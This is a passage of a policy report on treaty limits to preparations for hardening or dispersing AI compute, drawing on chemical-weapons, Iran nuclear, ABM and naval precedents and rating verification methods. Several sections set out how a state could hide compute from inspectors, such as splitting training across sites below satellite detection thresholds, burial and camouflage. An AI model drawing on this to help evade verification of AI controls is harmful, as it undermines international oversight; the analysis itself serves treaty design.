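Open Skies flights could reveal new construction, but the treaty did not restrict it. Governments have seldom accepted limits on readiness itself. The clearest cases are the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for former weapons plants, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Each limited how quickly a state could turn something lawful into something forbidden, but compliance was much easier to check under some than under others.

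### Converted weapons plants

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its weapons plants and then destroy them or convert them to peaceful work. The OPCW reports that by August 2025, 14 states had declared 97 plants, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23.

Conversion saves a useful factory, but it leaves a working chemical plant on a site that once made weapons. The owner must therefore explain in detail how it will prevent "standby chemical weapons production capability" there. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the owner to destroy all specialised equipment and remove every feature that distinguishes the building from an ordinary chemical works. It does not define standby capability by a number, such as the weeks a plant would need to resume production.

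Specialised equipment includes the main production line, machines for filling munitions, special air filters, custom-built control panels and dedicated spare parts. Fire-fighting gear and medical rooms count as standard equipment and may stay. The entry for spare parts directly limits readiness, because a stored spare filter produces nothing itself, but it would help the owner restart sooner.

A converted plant may not make or use any Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemical, so it cannot produce thiodiglycol, which an ordinary dye maker may sell. It also may not do work that needs special equipment for highly toxic or corrosive substances, unless the Executive Council decides that the work poses no risk to the Convention's aims.

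Inspectors visit within 90 days of a request to convert a plant, and the member states decide whether to approve the request. At least 180 days before work starts, the owner submits an inventory that lists what it will do to each item. Inspectors watch the conversion. For the next ten years, they may enter the plant at any time, observe every area and activity, and take samples anywhere. The Council then decides which checks should continue.

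These are probably the strictest limits on readiness that states have accepted for civilian factories, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The owners had already admitted what the plants were for and agreed to give up the weapons, and there were few plants to watch. The rules also depend on a site's history, so they do not apply to a new pesticide factory with similar reactors.

The Convention also restricts readiness even when it allows a state to make Schedule 1 agents for research or protection. Most of this production must take place at a single small facility. Under OPCW rules, no reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. Production lines may not run continuously. The state must submit diagrams and an equipment inventory 180 days before it opens the facility, and give the same notice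 of any changes. Inspectors check the vessel sizes on their first visit.

The one-tonne national cap limits how much agent a state may have, while the vessel limits slow a state that decides to exceed it. Suppose each 100-litre vessel yields 20 kilograms per batch and five vessels each complete one batch a day. The facility would make one tonne in ten days but need about 36 years to match the 1,300 tonnes that Syria declared. A government that wanted a large stock would first have to build a larger plant. Inspectors can check the vessel limits by measuring the vessels, without having to judge what the government plans to do.

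### The Iran deal's one-year margin

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal designed its limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium they assumed one bomb required. Before an interim agreement in 2013, breakout time was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020). According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators were instructed to extend it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade. The Washington Institute reported that the US government thought a year would leave enough time to detect a violation and respond with diplomacy or force.

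The deal's technical commitments appear in the EEAS's *Annex I*, on the website of the European Union's diplomatic service.

| Item | Limit or check | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of Iran's oldest model | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms at up to 3.67 per cent, measured as gas | 15 years |
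| Place of enrichment | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Hot cells | Under six cubic metres, unless the parties' Joint Commission approves a larger one | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows | IAEA counts and numbers every one | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitors all production and purchases | 25 years |

Matthew Sharp (2026), in *Coming Up Short*, gives a simplified version of the breakout calculation. If the uranium-235 percentages are f for the feed, p for the enriched product and w for the depleted waste, the feed needed for each kilogram of product is

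(p − w) / (f − w).

Iran would need (90 − 1.5) / (3.67 − 1.5), or about 41, kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium to make one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, with waste at 1.5 per cent. Sharp rounds this to 40, so the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb would require 1,000 kilograms of 3.67 per cent uranium. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms, so it would have to make another 700.

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Each kilogram of 3.67 per cent uranium takes about 4.7 units to make from natural uranium, so 700 kilograms would take about 3,300. The permitted centrifuges could perform roughly 5,000 units a year, or a little over 400 a month. If Iran also installed two more groups of 170 machines every month, it would have its 1,000 kilograms by the end of the seventh month. Raising that material to weapons grade would take another 1,000 units, or just under two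 months. Sharp's total is therefore nine months, or closer to a year with the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment.

The deal therefore had to limit both stocks and machines. If Iran had started with 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium instead of 300, it could have skipped the first seven months. The same 5,060 centrifuges would have given it a breakout time of only two or three months, plus the time needed to reconnect them.

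Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, disputed the assumptions, arguing that Iran would keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges and would surely use them in a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied in 2015 that installation would limit Iran's speed, because Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 machines in a year and inspectors would notice an attempt to install 13,000.

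The Brookings commentary also opposed destroying the spare centrifuges, because Iran would then want factories to replace machines that wore out, and lawful production would make secret production harder to spot. The final deal followed this reasoning by having Iran put its excess machines into monitored storage and use them only to replace failed ones. Iran could resume making the old model only if the reserve fell to 500. In an agreement on AI compute, a counted stock of spare cooling equipment might likewise be easier to monitor than a factory that could keep producing it.

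FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry’s Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) raised a harder objection, that the one-year estimate left out any centrifuges Iran had never declared. The deal addressed this by controlling how centrifuges are made. Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, and declare the flow-forming and filament-winding machines that produced them. The Additional Protocol does not cover these machines, but under the deal the agency could monitor them continuously. The inventory still could not reveal tubes that Iran had hidden beforehand.

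The deal also allowed a delay of up to 24 days if Iran and the IAEA disagreed over access to an undeclared site. They had 14 days to settle the dispute, the Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. That delay was tolerable with a breakout time of a year, but it would use up most of a one-month breakout time.

Some of the limits covered the protection and dispersal of facilities. Iran's Fordow plant lies inside a mountain, and the 2015 nuclear deal barred uranium enrichment and all nuclear material there for 15 years. Iran also agreed to keep enrichment at one site and to store newly made advanced centrifuges above ground. These terms are the nearest modern precedent for a limit on hardening and dispersing AI compute, but they left part of Iran's programme protected, because the main enrichment hall at Natanz was underground.

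Weapons design was much harder to control. Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosions on computers, and to obtain approval before acquiring certain detonation systems and high-speed cameras. Inspectors could look for a large camera but had little chance of finding a simulation on an ordinary computer. The annex has no monitoring procedure for weapons design comparable to the one for rotor tubes.

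The United States left the deal in May 2018. In January 2019, while Iran was still complying, the US director of national intelligence again put the breakout time at about a year. Iran began to exceed the limits a year after the US withdrawal. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of the breakout time ranged from three to six months. Those estimates did not include making the weapon itself, which former US officials thought might take another year. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran had announced its steps in advance and that American officials saw no decision to build a bomb.

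Iran's breakout time would have shrunk even if the United States had stayed in the nuclear deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that it would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year, as Iran installed better centrifuges under its agreed plan.

The same caps would now achieve less. By 2025 Iran was installing about six groups of centrifuges a month, and Sharp estimates that each machine did about six times the work of the old model. Even if Iran gave up every installed centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, its breakout time would be only six or seven months. That assumes Iran has enough machines in reserve, which the IAEA has been unable to check since 2021. Iran's engineers would also keep their experience, whatever equipment a new deal removed.

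Attempts to negotiate a replacement for the JCPOA have not lasted. The United States negotiated an interim memorandum with Iran in May 2026, according to *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time*, published by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University. In June, Acton (2026) warned in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* that imprecise terms put the new deal at risk. By the end of July, JINSA (2026), a Washington advocacy group, was calling President Trump's framework defunct.

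### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty originally allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. It prohibited both a nationwide defence and "a base" for one. In its analysis for the president, the State Department (1972) explained that the ban on a base covered any radar capable of supporting a nationwide defence, even one built for another purpose.

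A nationwide defence would have needed several very large radars, each taking years to build. Factories could make interceptors faster, and indoors. The radars were therefore the long-lead item, the component that takes longest to obtain and so sets the breakout time. A state that finished the radars in peacetime could have added the interceptors later.

New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so they could detect approaching missiles but were poorly placed to guide a defence of the interior. The two governments also agreed a limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A radar's average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres could not exceed three million. A radar that emitted 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna would be exactly at the limit. Radars above the limit were lawful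 only at permitted places, or for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties.

The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory. Each relied mainly on its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A joint commission discussed suspected violations.

In July 1983 American analysts identified a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) placed it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and found that it faced north-east across Siberia. One of its two main buildings was 95 metres long and would apparently be 86 metres high. The analysts compared it with similar radars and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. They thought the exterior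 could be complete by 1986, so the United States still had about three years' warning despite missing the early construction.

The radar's purpose was harder to establish. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that it could direct interceptors as the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence. In the secret photographic report, analysts judged that it was for early warning, because its antennas leaned at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, while the radars of Moscow's missile defence leaned at 25 or 30 degrees.

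Under the treaty's siting rule, this finding was evidence of a violation, because an early-warning radar could not lawfully stand so far inland and face the interior. The finding would have helped the Soviet side if the treaty had banned only radars intended for missile defence. The Soviet government could defend the radar only by invoking the exemption for space tracking, which depended on the radar's purpose. In an internal note from December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty.

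The violation does not appear to have been part of a plan for nationwide defence. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon cites two former Soviet experts who said that cost determined the choice of site. A lawful site in the far north would have required building in terrible weather with no infrastructure. A data centre owner might break a limit on AI preparations for similarly ordinary reasons, and other governments could easily mistake this for a plan to break out.

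The physical evidence was clear, but resolving the dispute took years. The Soviet Union let members of the US Congress tour the site in September 1987 and halted construction the following month. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar but still denied a violation (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted an "open violation" in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Moscow had a strong reason to give in, because the United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

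The Soviet document *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* made a counter-accusation about a new American phased-array radar at Thule in Greenland. The treaty barred new early-warning radars in other countries but allowed existing equipment to be modernised. The United States called its work at Thule modernisation because an older radar stood there. A limit on AI compute would need a clearer rule for replacements, because data centre operators often replace their equipment.

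### Merchant ships and Pacific bases

In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped their battleships and aircraft carriers. Article XIV also prohibited peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships and converting them into warships. The only exception was stiffening decks to carry guns of up to six-inch calibre.

Under Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan froze their fortifications and naval bases on listed Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa (now Taiwan). They could not establish new bases there, expand repair facilities or strengthen coastal defences, although they could replace worn-out weapons. The freeze did not cover Hawaii, Singapore or Japan's main islands.

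The treaty created no inspectorate and required no reports on merchant ships or fortifications. Governments relied on diplomats, port visits, travellers and spies. An observer on a quay could see a gun but could hardly judge the strength of a deck beneath its planking, and a strong deck also had commercial uses.

The exception for six-inch guns became important after war began in 1939, when Britain converted about 50 liners into armed merchant cruisers, many of them with guns of that size. Japan found another way round the rule, because Article XIV covered only merchant ships. In the mid-1930s it began two naval support ships, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, designed to allow later conversion into aircraft carriers. Each conversion took about a year.

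Fortifications were easier to observe in busy ports such as Manila and Hong Kong, where many foreigners lived. Japan restricted foreign access to the Pacific islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate, which separately banned fortifications. Many Americans suspected that Japan had secret bases there. Historians have generally found little major military construction on the islands before the late 1930s. But without inspections, Japan could not convincingly disprove the suspicion, and it showed little interest in trying.

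Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. The United States was slow to build the defences it had forgone. In 1939 Congress refused to fund harbour improvements at Guam, partly to avoid provoking Japan, and the island was still almost undefended when Japanese forces captured it in December 1941. The treaty was only one cause, along with budgets and politics. But when construction takes years, a freeze on it can leave a country exposed long after the freeze ends, especially if a rival prepares sooner.

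### Rules that do not depend on intent

Any limit on readiness faces the objection that inspectors cannot measure intentions, so drafters have banned certain physical features whatever their purpose. For example, a 120-litre vessel in a Schedule 1 facility is a violation even if the scientists want it for medical research.

Such rules inevitably prohibit some harmless things, so treaties need exceptions. These work better when other members must approve them in advance. Iran could ask the Joint Commission to approve a larger hot cell, and the owner of a converted chemical plant can ask the Executive Council for permission to handle toxic substances. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could invoke the ABM Treaty's exemption for space tracking without anyone's approval, and did so only after the radar was discovered.

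A limit works better on an item that takes a long time to build, because other governments then have time to react even if they discover it late. At Krasnoyarsk, they still had years to respond. An item that a state could install in six weeks would need almost constant monitoring. It also helps if outsiders can see the item and if it has few ordinary uses, so that finding one suggests prohibited preparation and the limit does not burden normal business.

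Few items meet all these conditions. A large radar is slow to build and easy to see, but it has several uses. Centrifuge rotor tubes have a narrow use, but they are small and made indoors, so inspectors must count them on site. Stiffened decks were hard to see and had ordinary uses, which made Article XIV especially weak. If no single item is suitable, negotiators can limit several together, as they did with Iran's uranium and centrifuges.

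The long-lead item can also change as technology improves. A cap of 5,060 centrifuges constrained Iran much more in 2015, when it had little experience installing better machines. The parties to the ABM Treaty foresaw a similar problem and agreed to discuss specific limits if missile defences based on "other physical principles" appeared. Chips and data centre designs change faster than radars did, so an agreement on AI compute would need to recalculate its limits on a fixed schedule and include a rule for which limits apply if the parties cannot agree on new ones.

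## Which preparations shorten the time to protect AI compute, and what traces do they leave?

Iranian strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, giving governments an immediate reason to protect such sites. The UAE has since been revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources. The original plan was for a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE will now probably spread most of the project across the country. Officials are considering putting some data centres underground or inside mountains, and may add blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

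In October, Ukraine struck three of the six data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex within a week, after Russia had struck data centres in Kyiv. Russia's digital ministry then recommended underground halls or bunkers for the most critical data centres, whoever owns them, as Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) reports. Industry sources expected Yandex to take up to six months to replace its damaged equipment.

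Either government could justify these steps without planning to escape mutual sabotage, which makes a treaty between the United States and China harder to write. A hall built inside a mountain to protect American chips in the UAE from Iran would also protect them from China. China would want to limit such halls, and the UAE would have good reason to refuse.

### What a state could prepare

A state that wanted to move its AI compute into shelter would need a protected hall, electricity, cooling and chips. To disperse the compute instead, it would need many smaller sites and the means to run them together. It could lawfully obtain any of these in advance.

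| Preparation | Work it saves later | Ordinary reason | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty underground or reinforced hall | Excavation and construction | Storage, disaster protection, future growth | Heaps of rock, lorries, concrete deliveries, tunnel entrances |
| Spare grid connection | Waiting for the utility and building a substation | Planned expansion | Power lines and a substation too large for the current load |
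| On-site generation | Waiting for any grid connection | Slow or unreliable grids | Exhaust stacks, gas pipelines, air-quality permits |
| Stored transformers and cooling plant | Factory queues | Breakdowns and shortages | Orders and heavy transport, but little to see in a warehouse |
| Chip stockpile | Purchase and delivery | Shortages, export controls | More chips bought than are running |
| Prepared secondary site | Land, foundations and connections | Backup for the main site, nearby customers | Cooling and power equipment at a site that gives off little heat |
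| Networks and software for training across sites | Months of engineering | Too little power in any one place | Fibre works, network equipment, specialist staff |
| Standing contracts and permits | Negotiation and approval | Faster expansion | Public permit files, suppliers' records |

Some of these traces are useful only when two records are compared. Suppose a company buys transformers for 500 megawatts of computing but operates only 200. The transformers for the other 300 megawatts must be in storage, at a building site or somewhere that outsiders have not found. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists data centre suppliers' documents among the ways to find hidden sites. Comparing transformer purchases with operating capacity resembles the IAEA's comparison of rotor tubes with centrifuges, but it is weaker because factories, railways and the public grid also buy transformers.

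### How long each part takes

Construction above ground is fast. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images and permits, and its *AI data centers* reports that they go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for very large sites. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio consists partly of weatherproof tents, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, so an unprotected hall can be built quickly.

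Estimates of how long it takes to build a protected hall differ widely. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, told Jones (2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*) that it would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground, and cost about twice as much to build. If an ordinary data centre takes two years, a buried one would take six to ten years by the first estimate and perhaps little more than three by the second. Hall has an interest in making bunkers look practical, and most of the company's clients want small ones.

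Small installations may take far less time. Two American companies, Traysar and Armada, are developing AI compute that the US military could bury quickly with a truck-mounted drilling platform, according to ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026).

Getting an electricity supply can now take longer than constructing the building. In the United States, the average wait for a large power transformer is about 128 weeks, or nearly two and a half years, and the biggest units take three to five years, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Some suppliers of switchgear, the equipment that isolates electrical faults, are almost sold out until 2029. pv magazine (2026) reports that demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose by 274 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

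A company that generated its own power to avoid waiting for a grid connection would have to wait for generating equipment instead. GE Vernova had a backlog of 100 gigawatts of gas turbines in early 2026, and the law firm Foley notes that Mitsubishi Power has sold out through 2028. Electrical equipment makes up less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, but one late part can stop the whole project. Tom's Hardware reports in *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* that builders were working on only a third of the about 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2026.

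The shortage gives everyone a good reason to stockpile. Power Magazine reports that utilities have begun to treat early purchases of transformers and switchgear as a competitive advantage. A company with 20 spare transformers could be preparing for an expansion, a breakdown or a move underground, and its orders would look the same in each case.

These waits are also longer than a determined government would need, because they apply to commercial customers. A state in a crisis could take transformers from factories or from its own exposed data centres. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers* that President Putin ordered an emergency seizure of data centre capacity after the Ukrainian strikes. Negotiators who used market lead times as the breakout time would probably overestimate it.

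### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's database covers 96 AI data centres, whose computing equipment can together draw 15.1 gigawatts. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Researchers can therefore use commercial images and public documents to locate a large share of the world's AI compute. Most of the compute they can locate is in the United States, where owners have made little effort to hide it.

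Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse. The cooling also reveals roughly how much power the computers use. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, implies about 212 megawatts, assuming three gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton. Most estimates are less exact, but Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its figures for computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

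Satellite images are especially useful for tracking construction. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structure of a data centre in Ajman was complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how the owner plans to arrange the computer racks.

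Outsiders have already enforced a limit on equipment in this way. In 2024 the authorities in Memphis offered the AI company xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025, and after public complaints xAI began to remove the extra ones. By October, 12 were visible. Outsiders could count the turbines because they stood outdoors, but they could not have counted transformers stored in a warehouse.

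A prepared but empty site would have a substation and chillers but give off little heat. FAS suggests further research on thermal images, and notes that a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres. Such images might distinguish a working data centre from an idle one, though an owner could run heaters or a few old servers to make an idle site look active.

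Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place beside a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. An automatic classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

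Larger sites might escape notice if they are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They also report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Those could include a stockpile, which, unlike a data centre, would use no power.

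A large hidden site would still need electricity and staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that satellites can see the transmission lines serving large users. But aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check for hidden computers. Technicians must also be on hand constantly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

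Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite those interruptions as a reason a state would struggle to train a leading model on the seabed. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely ways to hide compute. An underwater site would be easiest to notice while shipyards built its capsules and ships laid its cables.

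### A worked breakout time

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a state needs 24 months to build a protected hall, 18 to obtain power, 12 to obtain cooling and 9 to obtain chips. It can work on all four at once, but it needs another three months for installation after the last one is ready. Then

breakout time = longest unfinished task + 3 months.

| Completed in advance | Longest unfinished task | Breakout time |
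|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hall, 24 months | 27 months |
| Chips only | Hall, 24 months | 27 months |
| Hall only | Power, 18 months | 21 months |
| Hall and power | Cooling, 12 months | 15 months |
| Hall, power and cooling | Chips, 9 months | 12 months |
| Everything | None | 3 months |

Stockpiling chips alone saves no time because the chips can't be used until the hall is built. If the hall, power and cooling are already in place, the stockpile saves nine months. The danger of a preparatory step therefore depends on what other preparations the state has made.

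The order in which a treaty limits these steps matters for the same reason. If it bans advance work on one item and the state prepares the other three, breakout would take 27 months under a ban on empty halls, 21 under a ban on spare power, 15 under a ban on stored cooling, and 12 under a ban on chip stockpiles.

If the other parties take two months to notice a breakout and four to respond, any one of the four bans would be enough. But if they take a year to notice, because the digging looks like work on a storage depot, they would need 16 months, and only the bans on halls and spare power would give them that long.

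A second ban would limit the harm from poor detection. If a treaty banned only empty halls and inspectors missed one, breakout time could fall to three months, but it would still be 21 months if the treaty also banned spare power.

Real lead times could change which items shorten breakout time the most. If power took 29 months, about the average American wait for a large transformer, breakout time from nothing would be 32 months. A finished hall would not shorten it, while stored transformers would cut it to 27 months. Negotiators would then want to limit transformers first, even though a transformer in a shed is far harder to see than a cavern. A state might also take chips and cooling units from its exposed data centres, if it could do without them during the move. Limits on stockpiling either would then achieve less than the example suggests.

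### Spreading the work over many sites

The calculation assumes that the state needs one large hall. Developers have usually trained their biggest models at one site because the chips must exchange results constantly. To train across several sites, they need fast fibre links and software that lets each site work longer between exchanges. They have a good commercial reason to develop both, since a single site may not have enough power.

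Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this kind of distributed training to let many data centres work as one. They warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Dividing 100,000 H100 chips into groups of that size would take 20 sites. Each would draw well under 10 megawatts, the level above which satellites can reliably find data centres.

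Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state can adapt existing small buildings in six months and supply them with power and cooling during the same six months. Getting chips still takes nine months. If the state's networks and software are ready, breakout time falls from 27 months to 12, and getting chips becomes the longest task. A chip stockpile, which saved no time in the earlier example, would now cut breakout time to nine months. A ban on large empty halls would not affect breakout time.

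Networks and software are therefore the most important preparations for dispersal, and software leaves almost no physical trace. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Under a limit on readiness, inspectors would also need to know how quickly an owner could move the chips.

Spreading compute over longer distances usually makes training less efficient, and each site needs technicians and spare parts. Twenty ordinary buildings are also easy to damage once a rival knows where they are, so dispersal protects compute only if the rival cannot find or strike enough of them. The UAE's revised plan might help against a limited drone attack but would offer less protection against a large military power.

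A state might not need distributed training. Chips exchange much less data when running finished models than when training new ones. Scher and Thiergart propose connections fast enough for a model's text output but too slow for training. AI systems doing research would mostly be finished models, though some of their experiments would involve training. A state could spread many of these systems across ordinary data centres with little preparation.

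### Security against theft or protection from attack?

Governments and researchers want data centres to be much more secure. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, warns that China and Russia may try to steal from or sabotage them. Its paper *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that owners should build in protection from the start because adding it later is harder and more expensive. This advice is sensible, but a rival would struggle to tell a company following it from one preparing to harden its compute.

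Many of the proposed measures protect model files rather than buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends dividing the computer system into separate parts, restricting physical access and using data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, wants stronger controls on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. None of these measures would stop a missile or keep the computers running after a power cut, so a treaty could allow them without limits.

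Measures that protect files would, however, make covert sabotage harder. A data diode that stops hackers from copying a model may also stop them from corrupting it, and tighter staff checks apply to saboteurs as well as thieves. A rival that could no longer interfere covertly would have only open attack left, so a treaty that allowed strong file security would leave data centres vulnerable mainly to the methods most likely to start a war. Any government would still find it hard to accept a ban on protecting files.

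Protecting against theft and protecting against destruction sometimes require opposite choices. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a way to resume an interrupted training run and a portable copy of the model. An owner would keep few copies to reduce the risk of theft, but several in different regions to protect against missiles. Distant copies preserve the training already done but don't replace destroyed chips.

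Other measures protect the building or its supplies. Jones reports that data centre owners already use vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. These protect against car bombs and intruders but would do little against a heavy missile, so a treaty could probably permit them up to an agreed strength. Backup power and cooling are harder to classify. Every serious data centre has some to keep customers' services running, but a much larger reserve would let it keep operating after an attack on its substation. Such an attack is one of the less destructive ways to disable a data centre.

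The most ambiguous measures protect against both spying and attack. Spies can sometimes recover secrets from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, and FAI notes that current standards rarely require enough protection against this. Metal shielding around a room would block these signals without strengthening the building. Burying the room would also weaken the signals, but it would protect the room from bombs too. A treaty could allow shielding and prohibit burial, provided that shielding protected against spying equally well.

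Concealment has the weakest case for an exemption. Russia's ministry wants existing data centres to be less visible from the air, which Heins (2026) lists alongside reinforced structures and drone defences in *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. Camouflage does almost nothing against a hacker or a dishonest employee, and it interferes with verification. Owners sometimes keep locations secret to deter intruders, but this may not work for long against a state. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map purporting to show the UAE's largest AI site, whose location had not been public, and two people confirmed the location to Reuters.

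A treaty that limits hardening could use a division the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already made. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), published in July, covers access, management, computation and data storage, and leaves the site perimeter, building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. The limit could exclude nearly everything in the draft, but negotiators would have to go through the separate initiative measure by measure. If that initiative's guidelines recommend reinforced halls or large reserves of power before talks begin, the US government would be asking its companies to do what the treaty was meant to limit.

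## Which of the three mechanisms could verify limits on those preparations?

Even if the United States and China agreed which preparations to limit and which security measures to leave alone, each would still have to check that the other was complying, and no single mechanism would be enough. Chemical-style declarations with routine inspections suit sites that a government declares, complementary access suits sites that inspectors have questions about, and observation flights suit anything large built outdoors.

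The table rates how well each mechanism could verify limits on the preparations listed in the previous section. "Can verify" means inspectors or analysts who already knew about a site could normally establish whether it met the limit. "Can help" means they would get useful evidence but need something else to settle the matter. The ratings assume the limits apply to physical features regardless of their purpose, and that inspectors may look around from the start of a visit.

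| Preparation | Declarations and routine inspection | Complementary access | Observation flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty underground or reinforced hall | Can verify | Can verify | Can help |
| Spare grid connection | Can verify | Can verify | Can help |
| On-site generation | Can verify | Can verify | Can verify |
| Stored transformers and cooling plant | Can verify | Can verify | Cannot |
| Chip stockpile | Can verify | Can help | Cannot |
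| Prepared secondary site | Can verify | Can verify | Can help |
| Fast links between sites | Can verify | Can help | Cannot |
| Software for training across sites | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| Standing contracts and permits | Can help | Can help | Cannot |

The ratings for declarations look generous because they apply only to what a state has declared. If a government reports a store of 8,000 chips, inspectors can count them, but they can't tell from that count whether the government has another store it didn't report.

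Complementary access works best on things that nobody can move in a day. Halls, substations and most large transformers will still be there when inspectors arrive. But a few lorries could carry away several thousand chips overnight, leaving no residue to sample.

None of the three mechanisms could verify limits on software, because engineers need only a modest number of chips to develop a program for training across many sites. To control such software, governments would have to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including ways to find covert projects. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), proposes interviewing researchers and placing permanent auditors inside some organisations. These measures would be far more intrusive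 than visits to a warehouse. Negotiators would probably do better to leave the software unrestricted and limit the chips and network links it needs.

### What states would have to declare

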